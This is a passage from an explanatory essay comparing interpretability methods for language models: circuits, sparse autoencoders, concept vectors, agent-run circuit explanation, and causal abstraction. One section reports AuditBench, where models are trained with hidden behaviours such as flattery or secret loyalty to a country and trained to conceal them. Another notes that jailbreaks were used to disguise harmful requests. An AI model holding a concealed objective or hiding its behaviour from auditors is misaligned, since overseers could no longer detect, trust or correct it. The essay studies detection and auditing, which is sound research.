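Working out what the components did was harder. The team focused on a group they named "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's score. They compressed the information these heads use to choose a label into three dimensions without harming performance. They hypothesized that the three dimensions represent a label's place in a list, such as "second item".

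That explanation did not fully hold for other labels. Changing the punctuation between answers or removing the introduction made little difference. But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although Chinchilla also did badly at that version of the task. The team concluded that the heads use both position in the list and the identity of particular letters.

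In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the study by Lieberum and colleagues as an intensive effort that took months, and question whether it is practical to understand large models this way. Lieberum and colleagues don't say how long the study took, but they call the manual work "very labor intensive" and urge researchers to automate it. The team of seven studied mainly the last stage of one behaviour. Their paper is fairly strong evidence that human labour was a bigger obstacle than computation, but its methods are from 2023, before researchers had large sparse autoencoders.

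### The cost of training sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder replaces part of this labour with a large amount of initial computation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) is a collection of more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features. Each autoencoder was trained on between 4 billion and 16 billion tokens of text. Google DeepMind reports that the project used about 15% of the computation it took to train the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, or more than 20% of what it took to train GPT-3. The project also saved about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes) of activations.

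Google DeepMind has since done this for its newer Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of models with between 270 million and 27 billion weights, and adds multi-layer models for tracing circuits. According to Google DeepMind (2025), this took about 110 million gigabytes of storage, five times as much as before, and the tools have more than a trillion trained weights in total.

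Smaller groups can also train autoencoders. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes how to train them for an 8-billion-weight model on a single Nvidia A100 chip by generating activations during training instead of saving them to disk, but the chip has to generate the same activations again for each new autoencoder size.

Finding a concept vector takes far fewer tokens. If a contrast prompt has 50 tokens, the 200 runs for one concept process 10,000 tokens. The Gemma autoencoders needed at least 4 billion tokens each, enough to find vectors for 400,000 concepts. A researcher who cares only about honesty therefore has no reason to train an autoencoder to find it. But the compute needed to train an autoencoder doesn't rise with the number of questions researchers later ask, and sharing the autoencoder spreads that compute over many projects. Autoencoders also supply features that nobody thought to look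 for, though many of the 30 million overlap.

Both approaches require new work for each new model. Concept vectors don't transfer automatically, but a researcher can recompute them by reusing the same contrast pairs on the new model, which takes another 200 runs.

### Human time per attribution graph

Once a company has trained its transcoders, a computer can produce an attribution graph for a prompt automatically, but a person then has to group the graph's features and work out what they mean. When Anthropic announced the method in March 2025, it said this work took a few hours per graph, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work.

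The labour of reading graphs grows with the number of prompts, because each graph explains only one answer. With a concept vector, nearly all the work comes before the first use, and reading the concept on another prompt takes one multiplication per activation. A company that wants to monitor millions of conversations could check every one against 1,000 concept vectors, but could read graphs for only a tiny sample.

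### Costs that top-down work hides

Most of the work in a careful top-down study lies outside the 200 runs for a concept. Researchers have to know which concept to look for. They wouldn't write contrast pairs about tests, for example, if they had never suspected that a model represents whether it is being tested. Circuit researchers likewise need to know which behaviour to study. Sparse autoencoders don't require choosing a concept or behaviour in advance, but a researcher still has to notice the relevant feature among millions.

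A researcher also has to write the stimuli, and a badly chosen set can produce a vector for the wrong thing. To separate actual lies from lying as a topic, which Zou and colleagues' detector confused, the researcher needs lies that mention lying, lies that don't, and honest statements of both kinds, which makes four sets of texts. Each further suspected confound doubles the number of sets if the researcher wants every combination, so three confounds require 16 sets, or 1,600 texts at 100 per set. Running the model on the texts takes almost no compute, but the texts have to be convincing, and the researcher has to start again for each new concept.

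Some of the checking takes little extra compute. A researcher who saves the activations for 1,000 concepts can test each concept's vector on the examples for the other 999 without running the model again. But this finds only confusions with concepts already on the list.

For steering, researchers also have to choose a layer and a strength. Suppose they try each of 80 layers at 5 strengths on 100 test questions. That takes

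$$80 \times 5 \times 100 = 40{,}000$$

runs for one concept, 200 times as many as reading it, and more than patching every component of GPT-2 small. In practice researchers usually try fewer layers, but they then risk missing the best one.

### Automation by AI agents

By 2024, some researchers had gone beyond labeling features with language models and built agents, language models that can plan experiments, run code and revise their conclusions. In 2026, two teams tested how well agents explain circuits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received the components of six published circuits and had to work out what each component does. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, over 4.5 rounds of experiments. At that rate, the 45 Chinchilla components would take about 640 calls.

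The autonomous system's explanations often agreed with the published ones, but it did not consistently do better than a much simpler system in which the same model received a fixed set of results and answered once. Agreement is also a doubtful measure, because the model had memorised the name circuit. To test whether it was only repeating what it had memorised, the researchers mixed shuffled numbers into the experimental results. Its accuracy fell sharply once these made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so it was using the evidence at least in part. In some cases where the explanations disagreed, the published one looked wrong. For example, one head that had been described as a previous token head gave the previous token its highest attention in only 42% of 150 ordinary passages.

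*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided memorised answers by testing an agent on 84 small transformers built to follow known programs. The agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by intervening on the network, with up to three attempts. The researchers also tried it on ten components that take part in adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. They worked out reference roles for these by hand and deliberately included some that look important but have little effect.

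| Model running the agent | Right category of role | Right overall task | Fee per circuit | Llama components explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | $1.76 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | $0.92 | 6 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | $0.40 | 1 of 10 |

These fees are tiny next to a researcher's salary. The small circuits have about two components each, so Claude costs about 90 cents per component, and 45 components would cost around $41. The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because there were only five categories and always guessing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The best model averaged 0.59 out of 1 on a harder measure, whether the written description was correct.

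Gemini had the best score for identifying the task in the small networks and the worst score on Llama, where it often mistook signals that correlate with the answer for causes of it. Good performance on artificial circuits may therefore be a poor guide to performance on real ones. The agents' main weakness was testing. The three models in the table almost always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but their experiments often left part of a hypothesis untested or failed because of coding errors. The team also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same information through Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without the prescribed steps. It intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases. In four of the others, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

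Newer models probably do better, but a person who has to check every explanation saves much less time than one would expect from the fees. In both studies, the agents also started with a circuit that someone had already located. That matters less now, because gradient methods can find candidate components with little compute.

So far, automation has probably helped bottom-up research more, because it had more manual work to automate. Agents could take on much of the top-down work too. Zou and colleagues already used GPT-4 in 2023 to write imitation quotations for their memorisation experiment, and an agent could presumably write the 16 sets of texts for a concept with three confounds. Neither agent study measured that kind of work, so they can't show which approach gains more overall. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando,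 2026) describes an agent that chooses which features to investigate and explains them. Such an agent could also help top-down researchers work out which concept to look for, the requirement that is hardest to automate by writing better prompts.

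## Direct comparisons on detection, steering and auditing

Concept vectors take far less work to find than sparse autoencoder features, but this is an advantage only if they perform as well. Since early 2025, several teams have compared the two on tasks including detecting a concept in a text, steering a model towards a concept, and finding out what a model is hiding.

The experiments below compare sparse autoencoders, from the bottom-up side, with concept vectors and linear probes, from the top-down side. Sparse autoencoders only partly represent bottom-up research, because they supply parts without showing how those parts interact, and none of the experiments tests a circuit.

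### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model. They reasoned that if autoencoders will ever help with ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already make possible something that simpler methods don't. They also expected autoencoders to have an advantage on this task. A probe on the whole activation can rely on any pattern that happens to accompany the harmful examples. A classifier that uses only a few interpretable features has fewer such patterns to use, so it should work better on unfamiliar requests.

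For training, the team combined a public collection of harmful requests with a collection of harmless ones. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The hardest test had 3,850 examples and used different collections, jailbreaks and innocent rewrites.

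Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random harmful request than to a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A classifier with about 20 features fit them and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

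Part of the problem was that the autoencoder discarded information useful for detection. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activation, the score barely changed on familiar data but fell by 0.048 on the unfamiliar requests.

Smith and colleagues found the overall result hard to interpret. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do poorly. Or it may be such a combination, and this autoencoder may have missed some of those concepts. They guessed that both explanations were partly true. They considered the result a bad sign for the practical use of autoencoders and made research on improving them a lower priority.

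### Detection across 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained five standard kinds of classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text, then trained others on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose activations differed most between "yes" and "no" texts.

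A researcher who tries many methods and reports the best one can make almost any new method look useful by luck. To avoid this, the team simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on one set of examples, then scored that choice on a separate set. They compared a practitioner limited to the standard classifiers with one who could also choose an autoencoder. With plentiful training data, the second practitioner chose the autoencoder on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the first.

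The researchers had expected autoencoders to help most when data was poor. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, sets in which one answer made up only 5% of the examples, and sets with up to half of the labels flipped. Autoencoders did not improve the average result in any of these conditions. The researchers also tested eight tasks in which the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, and the autoencoder classifiers often generalised worse than a linear probe.

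One of these tasks helps explain why. A feature that the automatic labels linked to living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, scoring 0.99. When the team translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64. The feature responded to the English phrase but not to the French one, so its label suggested a broader concept than the feature represented.

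An earlier Anthropic study of biology-related misuse had found a slight advantage for autoencoders. It used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, and the share on which the autoencoder beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still used only the last token. Once the baselines included a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the autoencoder's share fell to 8.7%. In a post about the project, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers write that "we really wanted SAEs to win" but that early gains repeatedly vanished against stronger baselines.

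### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The concepts came from the automatic labels on Google DeepMind's autoencoder features, so in principle each concept had its own feature. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which contained it. Some test texts used a related word in a different sense.

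To test steering, the researchers gave the model an ordinary instruction while pushing it towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then rated the answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($a$), followed the instruction ($b$) and read as fluent text ($c$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

which is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. An answer that talks fluently about the bridge but ignores the instruction gets 2, 0 and 2. An ordinary average would give it 1.33, but here it scores nothing.

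The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
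| Autoencoder feature, chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Zou and colleagues' reading procedure, adapted | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer, scoring about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one. The difference-of-averages vector did about equally badly on both. Larger models are presumably better at following instructions, so the gap may be wider for today's models.

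Autoencoders did poorly, but so did the top-down procedure that Zou and colleagues used for honesty. The comparison is somewhat unfair to that procedure because Wu and colleagues paired activations at random, whereas Zou and colleagues compared matched runs. The differences between random pairs also reflected unrelated subject matter, and many pairs didn't contrast the presence of the concept with its absence. The difference of averages, a simpler top-down method, was the best at detection, but its steering score was only about a quarter of prompting's.

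The linear probe was nearly the best method for detection but one of the worst for steering. Zou and colleagues had found the same gap between detection and steering with their utility direction.

A method can pass much of the detection test by noticing vocabulary, since counting words, which doesn't involve the network, scored 0.914. Autoencoders improved from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers picked the feature that best separated the training texts instead of relying on the features' labels. Much of the weakness was therefore in the labels, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Choosing better features didn't improve steering.

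### A partial rebuttal from 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated autoencoders because it relied on poor labels. They made new labels from posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. They measured how often each feature was active in each post and looked for the tag it predicted best. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

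Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features worked much better than in AxBench. On several forums the scores were close to those of LoRA, which had scored three to four times as high as autoencoders on that model. A random sample of features with their original labels still scored about as low as Wu and colleagues had reported.

Prompting remained ahead, and its scores rose too, probably because tags such as "baseball" are easier to work into an answer than the original labels. The test had also changed in a way that favours autoencoders. AxBench starts with a concept, and the researcher has to find a feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that matched at least one tag well. Their result shows that the best features can steer a model fairly well, but a researcher who needs a specific concept may find that none of those features represents it.

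### Known and unknown concepts

The main reply to these negative results is that the experiments tested autoencoders on the wrong kind of task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. In detection and steering, somebody has to name the concept, such as "basketball players" or "the Golden Gate Bridge", before the work begins. When a researcher asks which concepts predict whether people click on a headline, the concepts are the output. "Unknown" here means only that the researcher couldn't have named the answer beforehand. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

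Peng and colleagues also explain why autoencoders should lose to probes and prompting when the concept is known. A reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so a probe on the original has at least as much to work with. Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train models to follow instructions. A simpler representation could still be easier to learn from when examples are scarce, but Kantamneni and colleagues tested this and found no advantage.

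Concept vectors are poorly suited to discovery, because someone has to think of the concept first. An autoencoder provides a long list of candidates, and the researcher can check which ones matter. Peng and colleagues give two examples of success. One is finding concepts that predict partisanship in speeches to Congress, and the other is Anthropic's use of attribution graphs to see which concepts a model represents when it adds numbers or writes poetry.

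Both detection studies also made small discoveries of this kind. Smith and colleagues found that a feature for question marks was one of the best at separating their harmful and harmless requests. Only the harmless requests included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They fixed the data before running the main comparison. The fix probably helped the linear probe, which would otherwise have learned the same shortcut, so the published results understate the autoencoder's contribution.

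Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a well-known set of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to respond to bad grammar but often disagreed with the labels. Many of the sentences it flagged really were ungrammatical, and by a majority vote of three language models, 25% of the labels were wrong. In a set of human-written and AI-written texts, another feature led the team to notice that the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop.

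But the team then found both problems without the autoencoder. An ordinary linear probe flagged mostly the same mislabelled sentences, and another probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of general text, responded most strongly to punctuation. This weakens the reply, since simple methods could make these discoveries too. However, Smith and colleagues already knew what to look for when they tried the simple methods, and they thought they might never have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone.

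### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

A better test of the reply is an alignment audit, in which investigators try to find out whether a model has a hidden or unintended behaviour. The investigators don't know what they are looking for, so unsupervised features should be most useful here. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic audited a model deliberately trained with a hidden objective. Smith and colleagues counted auditing among the few encouraging signs for autoencoders. But an audit of one model can't show much about how well different tools work in general.

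Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each copy of the model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Some copies learned from example conversations and others from documents that described the behaviour. Because direct questions often revealed the behaviour, the team also trained each copy not to disclose it, using either a milder or a stronger method. These combinations gave 56 models.

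The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in each condition the team gave it one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described that behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model, or 896 times per tool.

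| Extra tool | Uses activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Having the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer for it | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering with an honesty vector | Yes | 22.3% |

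In the top three rows, a helper model wrote varied prompts and returned all the results at once. The same techniques made no difference when the agent had to write the prompts itself. Marks and others had used the top two techniques in the earlier audit, so the most useful methods from that audit may be ones that don't look inside the model.

Autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model, and the top-down honesty vector was worse than no tool. Interpretability tools as a group helped with one type, models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. Average success on those models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%.

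This result counts against the claim that autoencoders are especially good at finding what nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't refute it, because the tool had several handicaps. It showed the agent the features most active on 50 generic prompts, and a secret loyalty might not show up there. The autoencoders came from another company, Goodfire, and presumably had not been trained on the altered models. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which produced good evidence in separate tests often didn't help the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't tell signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A more capable agent might do better with the same features.

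The advantage of text-based tools also depends on how the models learned their secrets. Raw text completion succeeded up to 86.6% of the time on models that learned from documents, perhaps because a model that has read descriptions of its own behaviour tends to reproduce them. The gains were modest for models that learned from conversations, and mostly disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confession. A real model's hidden behaviour might be more like the harder cases, where no tool helped much.

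One of the two best interpretability tools was another steering vector, which the team made by comparing prompts that tend to draw out confessions with ordinary ones. The other was an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations in plain language. Each beat the agent without extra tools on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The team had to name the concept of confessing in advance, but not the behaviour that the model would confess to. A vector for a general concept can therefore help to uncover something specific that nobody suspected, so the line between known and unknown concepts doesn't neatly separate the uses of concept vectors from those of autoencoders.

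### Usefulness and understanding

Prompting ranked first for steering in AxBench, and tools that work only with text ranked first in AuditBench. Neither prompting nor these tools explain a model's internal workings, so a method's rank in these tests doesn't show how well it explains the network.

Researchers use such tests anyway because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so they can't check an autoencoder's features against one. They argue that a method that gives real understanding should eventually help with some task. This is reasonable, but a method can fail a test for several reasons. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give only a small advantage in training classifiers.

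The success of linear probes is similarly limited evidence of understanding, since their score of 0.999 doesn't show that the information affects whether the model refuses. This may not matter to a company that wants to flag dangerous requests cheaply, as long as the probes keep working on new kinds of request.

Some experiments bear more directly on understanding. Because there is no list of a real model's true features to check against, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data from features they had chosen themselves. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of these features. This result is more worrying for bottom-up research than losing a comparison on detection, because it concerns whether the autoencoders find the right parts. However, real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than the artificial data.

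Steering with discovered features provides evidence in the other direction. Jørgensen and Hansen call it "controlled damage" and doubt its value in a commercial product, but they think it is a good way to check a label. Their labels came from correlations between features and tags, which often don't reflect causes. Yet when they removed the step that selected features for their likely effect on the output, steering worked nearly as well. This suggests that the labels described what many of the features cause the model to write about, at least among the best matches.

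Circuits would need a different kind of test, based on predictions like the one Wang and colleagues made about repeated names. One team could study a model's circuits and another its concept vectors, and both could then predict the model's behaviour on inputs that neither had seen. The test would also need a third team that only prompted the model, since it might beat both.

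## Testing a hypothesis about concepts against the network's mechanism

Researchers can test an explanation of a model by using it to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, or by changing something inside the model and checking whether the explanation predicts the result. Causal abstraction is the most formal version of testing by intervention, and it combines the top-down and bottom-up approaches. Researchers start with named concepts, as in top-down work, and write a small program that uses them to do the network's task. They then match each concept to a part of the network, make the same change in the program and the network, and check whether the two still agree.

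### Swapping a value between two inputs

Suppose a researcher thinks that a network computes exclusive-or by counting how many of its inputs are 1. The program, or high-level model, has one variable between the inputs and the output, the count $C$:

$$C = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } C = 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

An alignment pairs each variable with a part of the network. It includes a rule, $\tau$, that translates the activations of that part into values of the variable.

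The test is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on both, then runs it on the base again with the aligned part set to its value from the source. They also run the high-level model on the base with the variable set to its value from the source. This is activation patching with the high-level model's output as the prediction. Interchange accuracy is the share of base-source pairs for which the two outputs match.

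The two small exclusive-or networks from the discussion of Marr's levels are A, with $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $y = h_1 - 2h_2$, and B, with $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and $y = h_1 + h_2$. In A, $h_1$ always equals the count, so it is the obvious part to align with $C$. With (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the high-level model predicts 0, because the source has a count of 2. In the network, the swap changes $h_1$ to 2 but leaves $h_2$ at 0, so the output is 2. The test fails even though A computes the count, because $h_2$ also depends on the count and the swap left it at its old value.

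If the researcher swaps the whole hidden layer instead, the state becomes (2, 1) and the output is 0, as predicted. A now passes on every pair, but so does B, which can't be counting because its hidden state is (0, 0) for counts of both 0 and 2. Swapping the whole hidden layer makes any network give the source's answer, and the high-level model gives that answer too, because the count alone determines it. Any network that computes exclusive-or correctly would therefore pass.

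Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a stricter definition of causal abstraction. For a network $L$, a high-level model $H$, every input $x$ and every intervention that sets some internal values $I$ to $i$, it requires

$$\tau\big(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

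In words, intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the high-level model. The results must match on the internal variables as well as the output. B fails because $\tau$ would have to translate (0, 0) as both 0 and 2. Interchange accuracy does not detect this failure because, in practice, researchers compare only the outputs.

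Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. For B, the counting explanation is only behaviourally faithful.

### Learning the alignment

Before 2023, researchers usually aligned each variable with its own set of neurons and searched through the possible sets by brute force. Geiger and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. Their network computes "and", which is true only if both inputs are 1. It rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, adds the results and subtracts 1.8, and a positive total means true:

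$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \quad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \quad y = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

The high-level model has one variable for each input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable should make the answer true. Swapping $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is false. But if the researcher first rotates the hidden state back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates are the two inputs, and swapping the first coordinate gives the right answer. The network does have the high-level model's structure, but along rotated directions in the hidden state rather than in individual neurons.

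Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns a suitable rotation. If $R$ is the rotation and $P$ keeps only the coordinates aligned with the variable, the swap turns the base activation $h_b$ into

$$h' = h_b + R^\top P R\,(h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_s$ is the source activation. Training adjusts $R$ to make the network's output after each swap match the high-level model's prediction, and leaves the network's own weights alone. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), researchers describe DAS as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates. They reserve some of those coordinates for activity that has no effect on the behaviour under study.

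In network A, only the direction (1, −2) passes the counting test on all 16 pairs of inputs, and its components are the network's output weights. The four hidden states score 0, 1, 1 and 0 along it, so the search would find a direction for the *answer* and mislabel it as the count. The same happens in B with the direction (1, 1).

| Part aligned with the count | Pairs that match in A | Pairs that match in B |
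|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ alone | 10 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| The best single direction | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| The whole hidden layer | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

For comparison, making no swap would match on 8 of the 16. A counts and B doesn't, yet they get identical scores under all three alignments. Here, whether the hypothesis passes depends only on how freely the researcher may choose the alignment.

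The swap along (1, −2) can also produce a hidden state that none of the four inputs produces. With (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the result is (0.8, 0.4). Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about this kind of effect. Makelov and others argued in 2023 that swapping part of an activation can switch on pathways that are dormant in ordinary runs, and so misrepresent how the network works. DAS's developers replied that the method's explanations still predict and control behaviour. That is a fair defence if the goal is control, but it doesn't answer the objection for someone who wants to know how the network normally reaches its answer.

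High-level models with more variables provide harder tests. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to say whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. Their main hypothesis had one variable for whether the first pair matched and another for the second. In the first layer, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of 1.00, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. A rival hypothesis, in which the network stores the first object until the end, stayed near 0.50, which is chance.

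They also tested whether the variables were what their names suggested by looking for smaller parts within each one. In the equality network, they couldn't split the "first pair matches" variable into representations of the objects. In BERT, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, they found a variable for whether one word implies another, such as "dog" and "mammal". It also scored 1.00, but it split almost perfectly into representations of the two words. This further test showed that the network had stored the two words rather than the relation between them, which the perfect score had not revealed.

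Researchers have since used DAS to look for variables that represent numbers. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the training for subspaces of several sizes, keeps the best one, and scores it on swaps left out of training.

### How Alpaca compares prices

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-weight language model trained to follow instructions. They asked it to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, and it was right 85% of the time. Their version of DAS also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. They compared four high-level models, all of which would solve the task perfectly.

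| High-level model | What its variables represent | Highest interchange accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The whole range, as one variable | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

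The two boundary hypotheses did as well as could be expected given the model's own accuracy, or slightly better because a swap sometimes corrects one of the model's mistakes. The other two did only a little better than a random rotation.

The boundary test is harder to pass by accident than the counting test, because neither variable determines the answer alone. Suppose the base question is whether $9 is between $3 and $8, and the source question is whether $6 is between $5 and $9. Both prices are above the lower limit, so swapping the left-boundary variable should leave the base's answer as no. An alignment that copied the source's whole answer would produce yes and fail.

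Wu and colleagues then tested whether the alignment worked in new conditions. They trained it on the range $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51, where its accuracy was 0.95, compared with 0.94 on the original range. Accuracy fell to 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the instruction, and also when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". They also ran DAS on a language model with random weights. Its accuracy there reached up to 69%, about what always guessing the most common answer would score, but dropped to 0% in every robustness check. These checks are the best evidence in the study, because they would probably have exposed an alignment that fit only the training examples.

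The study doesn't settle which hypothesis is right. In the abstract, Wu and colleagues present the model with both boundaries as the algorithm Alpaca implements, but the left-boundary model scored higher. They suggest this is because aligning two variables at once is harder. They also acknowledge that even a perfect score would identify a correct abstraction but perhaps not the only one, and that they could test only the algorithms they had thought of.

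### Benchmark results

A method's inventors usually choose tasks and measures on which it does well. *MIB*, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), instead compares methods on fixed tasks, with counterfactual inputs chosen in advance and a private test set. It covers four tasks (the name task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question) and five models, the largest with 8 billion weights.

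One track tests methods that locate a variable from a high-level model in a network's activations. DAS did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons, which fits their weak results in the detection and steering experiments. But the comparison favors DAS, which trains on the swaps that the benchmark scores, while an autoencoder is trained without reference to the task. The result shows that supervision helps when the researcher already has a variable in mind. Geiger is also a lead author of both DAS and the benchmark, though the private test set and public leaderboard make it easier for others to check the result.

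The other track covers circuits. For a circuit $S$, the full network $N$ and an empty circuit $\varnothing$ with every component disabled, Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a difference in logits between two answers. They measure $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and use two summary scores because researchers want different things from a circuit. Suppose a circuit leaves out the heads that lower the right answer's logit, and $f$ is 1.2. One score counts the extra 0.2 as an advantage, since the circuit performs the task well. The other counts it as an error, since the circuit no longer behaves like the network. Methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients, or that learn which connections to keep, did best.

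This helps make studies comparable, but a high rank in either track means only that a method finds the relevant parts, not that the researcher understands what those parts do.

### Alignments that fit any algorithm

DAS allows only rotations, so it assumes that a network stores each variable along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some networks seem to store some variables in other ways. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the alignment can be any reversible function, then under five assumptions *any* algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with *any* network that performs it.

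Two of the assumptions matter most. The first is that no layer gives two different inputs the same activations, so each layer keeps all the information about the input. The second is that for every possible output, some activation at each layer produces it. A flexible enough alignment function can then read whatever the algorithm needs from the activation, and after a swap it can choose an activation that makes the rest of the network give the predicted answer, so the alignment in effect does the computation itself. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task.

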